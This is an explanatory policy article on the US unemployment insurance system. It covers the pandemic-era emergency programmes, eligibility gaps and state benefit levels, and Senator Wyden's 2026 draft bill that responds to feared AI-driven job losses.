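# Unemployment Insurance After COVID-19: The Weaknesses Behind Senator Wyden's 2026 Bill on AI Job Losses

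## The unemployment insurance system, the pandemic and the October 2026 bill

Unemployment insurance (UI) is the joint federal-state programme that pays temporary weekly benefits to eligible people in the United States who have lost a job. It dates from the Social Security Act of 1935. On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft bill that would rebuild much of the system to prepare for job losses caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The draft, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would set national minimums for benefits that each state now sets for itself, add weeks of benefits in downturns and cover a wider range of workers. It would also create a Jobseeker Allowance, a federal weekly payment for jobseekers who get little or nothing from UI, and Transition Wages, an income during retraining for workers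 who lose their jobs to AI.

Three other Democrats co-sponsored the draft bill: Michael Bennet of Colorado, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Chuck Schumer of New York, the party's Senate leader. No Republicans did. The Senate Finance Committee's accompanying press release, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), lists endorsements from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for low-wage and unemployed workers; the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash support; and Employ America, a research group that argues for full employment. Wyden released a separate plan to tax data centres on the same day.

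In the release, Wyden called the existing support for people who lose their jobs "brittle and out of date" and said that it needed updating before the next economic crisis. The criticism that UI is out of date is common. Edwards, a labour economist, argued in an opinion essay that the country designed UI for the workers of the 1920s, that the programme's finances have weakened since the 1970s and that its benefits have become less generous since the 1980s. "Brittle" refers to how the system performs under heavy demand, which concerned Wyden because of the COVID-19 pandemic long before AI did. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Statement on GAO Reports on Unemployment Insurance*, he responded to work by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal programmes, and blamed long waits on old technology and underfunded administration. He added that the emergency expansions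 of 2020 had "papered over deep problems".

Wyden released a draft bill that was ready for filing, but accounts of its status differ. The Finance Committee calls it draft legislation, while CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) says Wyden introduced it. Blake's Newsweek article, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026), says "introduced" in the first line and "currently draft legislation" near the end. The layout of the text probably explains some of the confusion. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) has the standard wording of a bill that has been introduced and sent to committee, but the spaces for the committee's name and the bill number, which a bill gets on introduction, are blank.

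The draft's near-term prospects are poor. Blake noted that Democrats lacked a Senate majority and that the draft was unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Democrats won the November midterms, but the 119th Congress sits until 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors would have to file again in the new Congress, where they would ordinarily need sixty Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and then President Trump's signature. An earlier version of much the same package failed to become law in 2021 and 2022, even though Democrats held the White House and both chambers and Wyden chaired the Finance Committee.

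### From layoff to payment

Suppose a hospital lays off a payroll clerk in mid-November 2026. The clerk has earned $1,000 a week for two years. To receive benefits, the clerk has to file an initial claim, the first application after losing a job, with the unemployment agency of the state where the work took place. Claimants usually file online or by telephone, and the form asks for their identity, recent employers and the reason the job ended.

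The agency then checks whether the clerk earned enough during the base period, the past quarters that a state examines to decide eligibility and benefit amount. In most states the base period is the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. For a claim in November 2026 that means July 2025 to June 2026, so the clerk's most recent four and a half months of pay do not count. This can disqualify someone who started work in the summer of 2026, though it makes no difference to someone with two years of steady wages.

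The agency then considers why the clerk left the job. It notifies the hospital, which can contest the claim. A clerk laid off for lack of work normally qualifies, but one who was fired for misconduct or quit without what the state considers good cause normally does not. The clerk must also be able to work, available for work and, in nearly every state, actively looking for it. If the agency denies the claim, the clerk can appeal and get a hearing.

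Formulas for the weekly amount vary. A common one divides earnings in the best quarter of the base period by 26. The clerk earned $13,000 in that quarter, which gives $500 a week. The replacement rate, the weekly benefit as a share of the worker's former weekly pay, is then 50 per cent. But every state also sets a maximum. Where it is $400, the clerk's replacement rate drops to 40 per cent. Someone who had earned twice as much would also get $400, which is 20 per cent of their former pay.

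Most states pay nothing for the first week. The clerk then certifies every week or two, reporting any earnings and job search, and the agency sends the money to a bank account or debit card. If nobody disputes anything, the first payment should arrive within about three weeks of the claim. Payments continue until the clerk finds work or runs out of regular benefits, the ordinary state-funded weeks of UI, which last up to 26 weeks in most states and fewer in some. After that, the clerk depends on Extended Benefits (EB), the permanent programme that adds weeks when unemployment is high. A trigger, meaning a set level of unemployment or a set increase in it, switches EB on or off in each state, and the clerk's payments stop if EB is off.

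Many unemployed people never file a claim. Some resigned, were self-employed or are looking for a first job, and others would qualify but do not apply. Analysts measure the reach of UI with the recipiency rate, the share of unemployed people who receive benefits.

### What Washington sets and what states set

The clerk's experience depends heavily on the state because federal law leaves the main decisions to the states. Each state's UI law sets the earnings a claimant needs, the benefit formula, the maximum benefit, the number of weeks, the grounds for disqualification and the tax rates on employers. Those taxes go into the state trust fund, the account that pays for regular benefits. The 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands each run a programme, so there are 53 sets of rules and 53 agencies.

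The federal government gives states grants to run their unemployment insurance agencies, holds the trust funds at the Treasury, lends to states whose funds run out and shares the cost of Extended Benefits. In turn, states must spend their unemployment taxes on benefits, give a fair hearing to anyone whose claim they refuse, cover most employees of state and local governments and of larger non-profit organisations, and take part in Extended Benefits. They may not deny benefits to a claimant for turning down a job that is vacant because of a strike. Federal law sets no general minimum for the weekly benefit or the number of weeks it is paid.

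States are free to ignore these conditions, but none would want to, because their employers would pay much more federal tax. The Federal Unemployment Tax Act (FUTA) taxes employers 6 per cent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, or $420. Employers in states whose programmes meet federal rules get a credit, normally 5.4 percentage points, which reduces the tax to 0.6 per cent, or $42. If the Labor Department found that a state's law no longer met the federal conditions, employers there would lose the credit and their federal tax would rise tenfold, on top of the state tax that they already pay. An employer with 1,000 workers would pay $378,000 more a year, and employers would quickly complain to the legislature. The state could also lose its administrative grants.

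Wyden's draft also works through this credit, whose federal conditions are listed in section 3304(a) of the tax code. The draft's opening sections add new conditions, including a minimum number of weeks of benefits and a minimum benefit amount. States would keep their own programmes and could still pay more, but they would have to bring their laws up to the new minimums by 1 January 2028 or risk their employers' credit.

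A federal minimum limits how far states can cut unemployment benefits to compete for business. Employers in a state pay for its regular benefits, so a legislature that wants to attract business has an incentive to keep both taxes and benefits low. In the press release for an earlier draft from the Senate Finance Committee (2021), Wyden described a "race to the bottom" in which one state after another cuts its programme. The objection is that a minimum also overrides states that chose a smaller programme on purpose, and that their employers would have to pay for much of the difference.

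### The pandemic, 2020–21

In the week that ended on 7 March 2020, Americans filed about 211,000 initial claims. Three weeks later they filed about 6.6 million, more than nine times the highest weekly figure before that spring, which was 695,000 in October 1982. The agencies had to handle these claims just after many of their staff had been sent home.

Congress responded within days, and it did so by building on top of the state programmes. It created three temporary ones:

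- Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), for people outside regular UI, such as the self-employed;
- Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation (PEUC), which added weeks of benefits for people who had used up their regular ones;
- Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation (FPUC), a flat weekly supplement of $600 and later $300.

The federal government paid for all three, but state agencies, which were struggling with regular claims, had to deliver them through the same offices and computers.

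| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March 2020 | President Trump signs the CARES Act, which creates PUA, PEUC and the $600 supplement |
| 28 March 2020 | The week ends with about 6.6 million initial claims |
| End of July 2020 | The $600 supplement lapses |
| 27 December 2020 | A second law restores the supplement at $300 and extends PUA and PEUC |
| 11 March 2021 | The American Rescue Plan Act extends all three programmes to early September |
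| June and July 2021 | About half the states withdraw early from some or all of them |
| 6 September 2021 | The programmes end |

By then, the system had paid about $850 billion in regular and temporary benefits to some 53 million people. In his statement on the auditors' reports, Wyden said the expanded benefits had saved millions of families from financial ruin. Few critics of the system dispute that the money mattered, but they object that Congress had to create temporary programmes to deliver it. PUA made up for regular UI's narrow coverage, PEUC for its short duration and FPUC for its low payments. Edwards took the need for a new programme during the emergency as proof of how inadequate the old one was. When the three temporary programmes expired, the permanent rules came back into force.

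That reading is fair but incomplete. The 2020 lockdowns stopped work for people who would not all have lost it at once in an ordinary recession, and a permanent system built for that peak would be far larger than most downturns require. The use of emergency programmes in 2020 does not show that each should have a permanent counterpart. The case for permanent programmes has to rest on ordinary years too, and reformers had long been making that case.

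### Proposals from 1980 to 2026

The case for national standards predates both the pandemic and current concerns about AI. NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) goes back to two bipartisan commissions that Congress set up: the National Commission on Unemployment Compensation, which reported in 1980, and the Advisory Council on Unemployment Compensation, which finished its work in 1996. The council recommended that every state set its maximum weekly benefit at two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. It also wanted states to count claimants' most recent earnings if the usual base period would disqualify them. Congress did not make either idea a general requirement. Wyden's 2026 draft includes both, with the same two-thirds figure.

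Wyden and Bennet published their own first version in April 2021, while the pandemic programmes were still running. "Our unemployment insurance system is broken, and it's been broken for decades," Wyden said at the time. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, reported that the proposal would require states to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, at no less than 75 per cent of a worker's former weekly wages. The 2026 text keeps both numbers, with the 75 per cent still subject to each state's maximum.

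Ferguson Melhorn, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, described Wyden's 2021 draft as a benefits package joined to a technology package. The technology part, which Wyden had first introduced as a separate bill, would have given the federal government $500 million to develop a claims system that states could adopt in whole or in part. The Chamber praised that part as a thoughtful answer to pressing needs, which suggests that a bipartisan agreement on technology might once have been possible. The 2026 draft's table of contents has no heading that mentions technology or the administration of claims, a notable gap given that Wyden calls the system brittle.

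A formal bill followed on 26 October 2023, this time with a partner in the House of Representatives, Don Beyer of Virginia. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) lists its aims as higher basic benefits, smaller differences between states, a permanent benefit for the self-employed and extra weeks of benefits that depend on economic conditions. The bill did not pass. Senator Michael Bennet's office later announced the reintroduction of the Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act, again with a companion bill from Beyer. According to the Finance Committee's release, the 2026 draft "builds on and expands" this 2025 bill, whose title mentions recessions but not AI.

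The 2026 draft has 33 sections after the short title, and only two of them, on Transition Wages and a pilot scheme for scholarships, make up the retraining programme that Wyden presented as help for workers displaced by AI. Nineteen others deal with regular benefits, ten with Extended Benefits and one with a tax credit for low earners. The remaining section creates the Jobseeker Allowance, which clearly builds on earlier plans for a permanent benefit for the self-employed. Under the opening sections, on regular benefits, what a worker receives does not depend on why the job disappeared. A clerk whose employer bought an AI system would get the same weekly payment, for the same number of weeks, as one whose employer went bankrupt.

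This history could count against the bill, as a set of old proposals presented as a response to AI, but it could also count in the bill's favour, because the case for most of the package does not depend on a forecast of AI job losses. If AI causes few, most of the package would still do whatever good or harm it would have done in 2021. The history also sets Wyden's draft apart from most other bills in Congress on AI and jobs. CBS News places the draft among a series of such recent bills, many of which would create training programmes. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes the bills in Congress as first steps and lists stronger unemployment insurance as part of a fuller response.

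### The claim that the pandemic's failures remain

Most arguments for the draft depend on the claim that Congress never repaired what broke in 2020. Blake's article repeated Wyden's phrase "brittle and out of date" without examining it. NELP, which has since endorsed the bill and is not neutral, made the fullest version of the argument in its brief two months before the draft. During the pandemic, according to NELP, lawmakers introduced "a patchwork of new programs" and avoided the harder work of fundamental reform. Without that reform, it expects a catastrophe for workers in the next major downturn. In May, the New York Times article *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman, 2026) gave a similar warning. It reported that economists are unsure whether AI will cause widespread job losses but agree that the federal safety net is not ready for such a shock,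 and that labour experts doubt UI would cover many of the workers most at risk.

The claim is that the permanent system still has the weaknesses that the emergency programmes masked: it leaves out too many workers, pays too little, stops too soon, and relies on agencies that would again fall behind and lose money to fraud if claims surged. The parts about benefit rules are fairly easy to check, since the rules are in statute and the emergency ones have expired. The parts about administration are harder to check, because a state can replace its computers or hire staff without any change in federal law, and the 53 agencies will not all have done the same. In *Making things better in your state*, a commentary on UI policy, Evermore (2026) notes that decades of neglect have left state agencies underfunded, but urges newly elected governors to start on administration at once, because they can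 improve it without waiting for a legislature.

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* raises a different problem, which fully repairing UI would not solve. The programme is meant to replace part of the wages of people who lose work involuntarily, and to steady the economy in a downturn by giving money to people who will spend it. Both purposes assume that claimants will soon return to similar jobs. If AI removes whole occupations, a worker may need a new trade, which six months of weekly cheques would not provide.

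New claims did not surge in late 2026. Evermore (2026), in *Evermore Economic Uncertainty*, counted 194,000 initial claims in the last full week before the end of October, the sixth week in a row below 200,000, and the number had risen only to 203,000 by 19 November. That is lower than in the first week of March 2020, before the pandemic layoffs surged. Evermore blames UI itself for the low numbers, arguing that benefits have become so hard to get that people no longer apply. Equitable Growth likewise finds that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment. But there is a less damning explanation for at least part of this. When employers lay off few people and hire few, unemployment rises mainly among graduates and others trying to enter the workforce, who have no recent wages on which to base a claim. If AI first reduces hiring and only later causes layoffs, the first people it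 harms will not appear in the weekly claims.

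## Who is covered and who is left out

Most unemployed Americans do not receive UI. On average, 28 per cent did in 2025, according to Fed Communities' *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?*, an article based on Federal Reserve research. *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, 2026) shows that the share varied widely by state in 2024, with 13 per cent in the fifth-lowest state, 23 per cent in the median state and 40 per cent in the fifth-highest. Rates were lowest in the Southeast and parts of the West, and highest in the Northeast, the Upper Midwest and on the West Coast. The median state's rate used to be higher, usually between 30 and 40 per cent from the 1980s until 2009.

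A state's rate is the number of people claiming benefits divided by the number of unemployed people in a household survey. The survey counts anyone without a job who is available for work and looking for it, including people who resigned and people who have never worked. States have never tried to pay all of them, so a low rate does not prove that a state is failing the people its programme is meant for. Following a claim through the eligibility tests in order helps show why UI misses so many unemployed people.

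### Where people drop out

A claimant needs wages from covered employment, which broadly means a job on which the employer owes unemployment tax. Self-employed people have no such employer, so a freelance designer or a driver working as an independent contractor usually can't claim benefits, however high their income was. Coverage therefore depends largely on who counts as an employee, which states define differently. A company that wrongly treats its workers as contractors avoids the tax, and the mistake may go unnoticed until one of them files a claim. Federal law also exempts some jobs from the tax, including most work that students do for the college they attend.

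Next, the claimant must have earned enough during the base period. In 2023 the minimum was $130 in Hawaii and $8,103 in Arizona, and the median across states was $2,500, according to figures that Cramer and Nunn quote. Someone working ten hours a week at $15 an hour would have earned $7,800 a year, sixty times Hawaii's minimum but less than Arizona's. New graduates who have not yet found a job fail this test in every state.

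Recent hires can also fail the earnings test because the usual base period leaves out their latest pay. Many states then check more recent quarters, and Minnesota normally uses the latest four from the start. In a state that does neither, someone who started a first job in July 2026 and lost it in mid-November would have to wait until January, when the base period moves forward a quarter and wages from July through September begin to count.

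Many more people are excluded because of how they became unemployed. Cramer and Nunn's figures imply that only about 38 per cent of unemployed workers in 2024 had been laid off. Most of the others had quit, were returning to the workforce after a break or were looking for a first job. Every state accepts some reasons for quitting, but some states accept few that are not the employer's fault. A parent who quits because a nursery has closed, or a worker who quits to move with a spouse whose job has relocated, may qualify in some states but not in others.

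Finally, the claimant must be able to work, available and actively looking. This rules out people who are too ill to work and, in some states, people who want only part-time jobs, even if their previous job was part-time and their employer paid tax on it. Rules on hours and family-related quits matter most to people who look after children or relatives, who are more often women. NELP's *Why Women Need a Stronger Unemployment Insurance System* (2026) argues that women face barriers to qualifying for UI and getting adequate benefits, and urges Congress to pass the 2025 bill.

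People who meet every eligibility requirement can still exhaust their benefits. Since 2000, several states have cut the maximum duration of benefits, while long-term unemployment has become a larger share of all unemployment. Cramer and Nunn estimate that the share of unemployed people who were eligible fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2000 and 2024. The share who received benefits fell by more than 9 points over the same period, so tighter eligibility probably explains only part of that decline.

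### People who never apply

In 2022, nearly 75 per cent of unemployed people who had worked in the previous year did not apply for benefits, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Fortune reported. Experts told the magazine that the number was still accurate. The figure is not the share of eligible people who did not apply, because the group includes people who had resigned or earned too little.

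Using the 2018 and 2022 rounds of the same survey, Cramer and Nunn found that nearly two-thirds of non-applicants did not apply because they believed they were ineligible. Combined with the application rate, this suggests that roughly a quarter of recently employed people applied, half thought they were ineligible, and a quarter did not apply for other reasons. These shares are approximate because the two results cover slightly different groups. Some of those who thought they were ineligible were probably wrong, but the survey did not verify eligibility.

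Non-applicants who thought they were eligible often said they expected to find work soon, disliked the programme, did not know how to file or found the process too much trouble. Recently unemployed workers in focus groups gave similar reasons and also mentioned a lack of trust. Differences between states also suggest that eligibility rules only partly explain who receives benefits. Cramer and Nunn found that differences in eligibility explained only slightly more than a quarter of the variation in recipiency. They could not include earnings rules in that estimate, so the true share is likely to be higher, but other research they cite suggests that earnings rules are unlikely to explain all the rest.

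This limits what changing eligibility rules can do. If a state began to accept lost childcare as a reason for quitting, a parent who had heard that people who quit get no benefits might still not apply.

### How PUA filled the gap

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) covered most of the people whom the ordinary tests exclude. It was open to self-employed people, independent contractors, gig workers, people who wanted part-time work and people with too little recent employment. Applicants had to be ineligible for regular benefits and certify that a listed COVID-19 reason had left them out of work or with too little work. The reasons included a closed workplace, illness, a sick relative and a child whose school had shut. The weekly PUA payment depended on past income but was at least half the state's average UI benefit, and recipients also got the FPUC supplement.

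For most of 2020, states relied largely on applicants' own accounts of their work because self-employment is hard to verify, and this left PUA open to fraud. PUA covered graduates whose job offers fell through because of the pandemic, but not those who had never worked and had no offer.

PUA reached many people quickly. According to Equitable Growth, the expansion raised the recipiency rate to as much as 88 per cent, though this average hid large differences between states. The figure probably overstates the share of unemployed people who received help. Many recipients in 2020 were not looking for work, because states had suspended the requirement to do so, and the household survey would not have counted all of them as unemployed. Fraudulent claims would have raised the rate further. Even so, the jump was far too large for these problems to explain fully, and it shows that much of the usual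 gap in coverage comes from the rules.

Several million people were still receiving PUA when it expired. Most could not switch to regular benefits, because PUA was only for people who were ineligible for them. A freelancer whose work had not returned, for example, was left with no unemployment benefits. Congress has not created a permanent replacement for PUA.

### What the bill would change

Wyden's draft would relax the ordinary eligibility tests and create an allowance for people who still get little or nothing. Apart from their effective date, its base-period rules match almost word for word those in the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), the bill it builds on. The details below on quitting, the earnings threshold, employee status and the Jobseeker Allowance come from the 2025 bill. The October draft covers the same subjects, but its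 figures could differ.

| Test | Current rule | Proposed rule | Source of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee status | Varies by state | The ABC test | 2025 bill |
| Minimum earnings | From $130 to $8,103 in 2023 | At most $1,000 in the best quarter and $1,500 in the base period | 2025 bill |
| Base period | Usually leaves out the latest completed quarter | Must count that quarter for anyone who would otherwise fail | October 2026 draft |
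| Reason for quitting | Varies by state | States must accept a list of family, safety and workplace reasons | 2025 bill |
| Part-time search | Some states require a search for full-time work | Looking for 20 hours a week, or half the claimant's usual hours if that is less, is enough | October 2026 draft |
| No UI, or very little | No general federal payment | Jobseeker Allowance of $250 a week for 26 weeks | 2025 bill |

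The new base period for the worker who started in July 2026 and lost the job in November would run from October 2025 to September 2026, so it would include one full quarter of wages. That could be enough, because $1,500 earned in a single quarter meets both parts of the earnings test. A worker who started in October would still have no wages to count. Arizona would have to lower its threshold, while Hawaii could keep its own. The U.S. Senate draft would also help people who earned little in their base period because they were ill or took unpaid or low-paid leave to care for someone. If they would otherwise fail the earnings test, the state would have to look back at least four more quarters.

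The long list of accepted reasons for quitting includes a family member's illness or disability, a spouse's job moving beyond commuting distance, the worker's own workplace moving that far, lost childcare with no reasonable alternative, and unusual danger at work. It also includes a worker's "reasonable belief" that the employer broke a law on matters such as wages, hours or discrimination, so the worker would not have to prove the violation. The U.S. Senate text of the 2025 bill separately protects people who leave because of domestic violence, stalking or harassment, and requires states to accept the worker's own attestation as evidence. That would help victims who never went to the police, but it would also make it hard for employers to contest a false claim.

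Two smaller changes in the 2025 bill would help temporary workers and students, who often fall outside UI. States would have to treat the end of a temporary assignment as a layoff, even if the worker had not contacted the employer afterwards. The bill would also remove the exemption for student jobs, so wages from a job in a college library, for example, could count towards a claim. Unlike the 2025 bill, the October draft has a section on suitable work, the standard for which jobs a claimant may turn down.

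#### The ABC test

The ABC test starts from the assumption that a worker is an employee. To treat the worker as an independent contractor, a company must show all three of the following:

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice;
- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business;
- **C:** the worker is customarily engaged in an independent trade or business of the same kind.

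A plumber who repairs a bakery's sink would normally pass all three parts and remain a contractor, but a baker who makes the bakery's bread would fail part B, whatever the contract said. Many states already use some version of this test for UI. Other states focus mainly on how much control the company has over the work, which makes it easier to classify someone as a contractor.

#### The Jobseeker Allowance

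The Senate Finance Committee presents the allowance as a way to ensure that "no one falls through the cracks". It would do most for people who have no covered wages at all, because none of the other changes would give them a claim. Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) sets out the conditions. Applicants must:

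- be unemployed or partially unemployed;
- have no right to regular UI, or a right to less than the allowance;
- be able to work, available for work and actively looking;
- be at least 19, or 18 if they have been in foster care, unless they have already finished high school;
- have an adjusted gross income below the maximum earnings on which workers pay Social Security tax, which is $184,500 in 2026.

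The payment is $250 a week, rising with inflation, minus any UI benefit. Anyone looking for less than 20 hours of work a week can get at most half. The allowance normally lasts 26 weeks and, like Extended Benefits, can last longer when unemployment is high. The federal government would pay the full cost.

The allowance would also help some people who qualify for regular UI, because it tops up small payments. Someone who just met the new threshold, with earnings of $1,500 in one quarter, would get about $87 a week from UI under the bill's 75 per cent formula, and the allowance would add $163.

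When unemployment is above 7.5 per cent, people who can document their self-employment could claim a supplement that brings their total benefit to roughly 75 per cent of their average weekly earned income in the last completed tax year. At lower unemployment rates, a freelancer who had earned $100,000 a year would get the same $250 as someone who had never worked.

The allowance would still not reach people who had stopped looking for work or who never applied. A flat national payment would at least be easier to publicise than 53 sets of state rules.

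### A freelance illustrator and a new graduate

A hypothetical illustrator earned $52,000 in 2025, or $1,000 a week, half from regular work for a children's book publisher and half from small jobs for restaurants and shops. By November 2026, all these clients have switched to AI-generated images. Under current rules, the illustrator would receive no benefit in most cases, because none of the income was wages from covered employment. The illustrator could argue that the publisher was really an employer, but in a state that mainly considers how much control the publisher had over the work, someone who worked from home and chose their own hours would probably lose.

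The ABC test would make the illustrator more likely to count as the publisher's employee. A restaurant could show that drawing is outside its usual business, but the publisher would find that much harder because illustrations are part of the books it sells. If the state agency ruled that the publisher was an employer, the half of the illustrator's income that it pays would count as wages. That half is $6,500 a quarter, well above the proposed threshold, and would qualify the illustrator for a UI benefit of $375 a week under the bill's formula. This is more than the Jobseeker Allowance, so the illustrator would not get both.

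If the agency decided that all the clients were genuine customers, the illustrator would instead get the allowance, which would pay $250 a week (a quarter of the previous income) for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total. If unemployment were above 7.5 per cent, the supplement would raise the payment to about $750 a week. The illustrator's support would therefore depend heavily on how the agency classified one client and on the unemployment rate.

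A 22-year-old who graduated in May 2026 and has never held a job gets nothing under current rules, because the graduate has no earnings in any quarter. A newer base period, the lower threshold and the ABC test would not change that. The allowance would pay $250 a week for 26 weeks while the graduate looked for work, or $125 if the graduate wanted less than 20 hours of work a week. The graduate would not get a supplement in a downturn, because the graduate has no history of self-employment.

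Equitable Growth says that research on AI and entry-level jobs is not yet conclusive, but that the exclusion of entry-level workers from most UI benefits is well documented. The bill's main help for graduates with no work history is the Jobseeker Allowance.

### Is the allowance still insurance?

Critics can object that the Jobseeker Allowance would turn an insurance programme into general assistance. In ordinary UI, as Equitable Growth describes it, benefits are tied to wage-based contributions and insure against losing those wages. The graduate has lost no wages, and no employer has paid tax on the graduate's behalf. The income limit is also too high to restrict the allowance to people in need. A graduate living with wealthy parents could claim it, because a single adult's adjusted gross income does not include their parents' earnings.

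Supporters can reply that the bill keeps the two kinds of help separate. Regular UI would still depend on past wages, while the allowance would be a smaller, flat, federally funded payment with its own rules. The allowance would also require people to look for work. Other countries already offer both kinds of help. Germany, for example, has an insurance benefit based on past earnings and a separate means-tested benefit for jobseekers who do not qualify for it or need more.

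The reply addresses the claim that UI itself would stop being insurance, but the allowance would still be assistance, and its supporters would do better to defend it as assistance. The summary from Senator Bennet's office lists no condition about why the applicant's last job ended. If the final rules had no such condition either, someone who quit without good cause or was fired for misconduct could lose UI and then claim $250 a week. Congress could prevent this by disqualifying such people for a period, but that would leave some of them with no income.

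### Would the ABC test harm freelancers?

The other main objection comes from people who want to stay independent. If hiring a freelancer meant registering as an employer and paying unemployment tax, some clients would hire a larger firm or someone in another country. California's experience supports this concern. In 2020 the state began applying an ABC test across much of its employment law, and some publishers stopped using Californian freelancers. That September the legislature exempted many more occupations, including illustrators. The test in the 2025 bill covers anyone "performing any service" and has no list of exempt occupations.

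But the bill's test would apply only to UI. California's law also affected the minimum wage, overtime and other protections, which made reclassification much more expensive for companies. Under the bill, a client would have to report the worker's earnings and pay state unemployment tax on them. Companies in many states already face a similar test. Supporters also argue that loose definitions reward companies that misclassify workers, because those companies avoid a tax their competitors pay, and that the workers learn they were misclassified only when they need benefits.

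This works well for a delivery driver or cleaner who depends on one company, but less well for an illustrator with a dozen small clients, because the paperwork could put a client off even if the tax was only a few dollars. The Jobseeker Allowance makes a compromise easier. Congress could exempt professionals who clearly run their own businesses and have several clients, and they could still claim $250 a week if their work disappeared.

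## How much benefits pay, and whether higher benefits slow the return to work

The average UI payment was $451 a week in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt. The average was $221 in Mississippi and $738 in Washington State. Washington's higher wages explain part of the gap, and much of the rest comes from the maximum weekly benefit set in each state's law.

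### Formulas and maximums

Most state formulas replace roughly half to two-thirds of earlier pay, up to a maximum benefit. The table below assumes steady earnings all year. The Mississippi and Texas figures date from January and come from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026). The Oregon and Washington figures apply to claims since the summer and come from the Oregon Employment Department's *Minimum and Maximum Weekly Benefit Amounts to Increase* (2026) and Makings's *Average annual wage is up 4.9%, triggering increases to various state benefits* (2026).

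| State | Share of past pay | Weekly maximum | Weekly pay at which the benefit reaches the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 50% | $235 | $470 |
| Texas | 52% | $605 | about $1,160 |
| Oregon | 65% | $902 | about $1,390 |
| Washington | 50% | $1,208 | about $2,410 |

Mississippi and Washington set benefits at the same share of past pay, but Mississippi's maximum is so low that a full-time worker reaches it at $11.75 an hour. Someone who had earned $2,000 a week would get 12 per cent of it in Mississippi and 50 per cent in Washington. Mississippi's highest benefit is less than Washington's lowest, which is $383 a week according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *New average annual wage estimates adjust unemployment insurance and paid leave benefits*.

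Texas is close to the middle of the range. In January 2026 Iowa's maximum of $622 was the median among the 53 programmes, and 21 programmes had a maximum below $500. Iowa's maximum for new claims now runs from $644 for someone with no dependants to $790 for someone with four or more (Iowa Workforce Development, 2026). About a dozen other states also add something for dependants, but the amounts vary widely. Massachusetts adds $25 for each one, while Pennsylvania adds $5 for the first and $3 for the second.

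Iowa, Oregon and Washington adjust their maximum benefits every year as wages rise. In many other states, the maximum stays the same until the legislature changes it. Florida's has been $275 since 1998, although prices have roughly doubled since then. Maximums can also rise suddenly. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2025) lists New York's as $504 in July 2025, and six months later it was $869. Virginia's rose from $378 to $430 over the same months, then to $478 in July 2026 under a new law described in the Virginia Employment Commission's *Virginia Unemployment Benefits Increasing in July* (2026).

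### Why Congress chose a flat $600

In March 2020 Congress wanted to bring unemployed people close to their full former income. Raising each person's replacement rate to 100 per cent would have matched that income exactly, but many states' old computers could not calculate individual percentages quickly. Congress therefore used FPUC to add the same $600 a week to every payment, roughly the difference between the average wage and the average UI benefit.

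The $600 a week from FPUC restored the average worker's pay but gave many lower-paid workers more than they had lost. Suppose a state replaced half of past pay, up to $400 a week. Someone who had earned $400 a week would get $200 from the state and $600 from FPUC, twice their former pay. Someone who had earned $1,000 would get $1,000, and someone who had earned $2,000 would also get $1,000, half their former pay.

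In *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates during the Pandemic* (2020), the economists Ganong, Noel and Vavra applied each state's benefit rules to survey data on workers' earnings. They estimated that 76 per cent of workers eligible for regular benefits could get more than their lost wages between April and July 2020, and that the median replacement rate was 145 per cent. The share was still roughly seven in ten after they allowed for taxes and lost employer benefits such as health insurance. They also pointed out that this was unfair to people who kept their jobs. A janitor whose workplace closed could typically collect about one and a half times their former wage, while a janitor who kept working through the pandemic might get no extra pay.

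The $300 supplement that Congress approved in December 2020 reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the same hypothetical state, only people who had earned less than $600 a week would receive more than their former pay. The December law also offered another $100 a week to people who earned most of their income from self-employment but were ineligible for PUA because they had just enough wages to qualify for a small UI benefit. NELP notes that some states signed up for this programme but never set it up.

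### Lost Wages Assistance

A six-week supplement filled part of the gap between the $600 and $300 payments. FPUC lapsed at the end of July 2020 while Congress argued over how much to pay next. On 8 August President Trump signed a memorandum creating Lost Wages Assistance, which used disaster-relief money from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Claimants were to receive $400 a week, of which FEMA would pay $300 and the states $100.

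States had no money set aside for their share. The administration then let them count the regular benefits they were already paying, and in most states the supplement became $300 a week. Agencies still had to build a new payment process because FEMA's rules differed from those for FPUC. They had to check that each claimant had lost work because of COVID-19 and was already receiving at least $100 a week in benefits. The $100 minimum excluded people with the smallest benefits, so someone receiving $95 a week got no supplement.

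The money ran out on 5 September, when fewer than half the states had the programme running, according to NELP. States that started late could still pay claimants for the weeks already covered, so many people received a lump sum after the programme had ended. A full six weeks came to $1,800, which helped, but people could not plan around it, and they had no supplement for the next sixteen weeks. In October the House voted to restore the $600 and the White House offered $400, but the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted a much smaller package.

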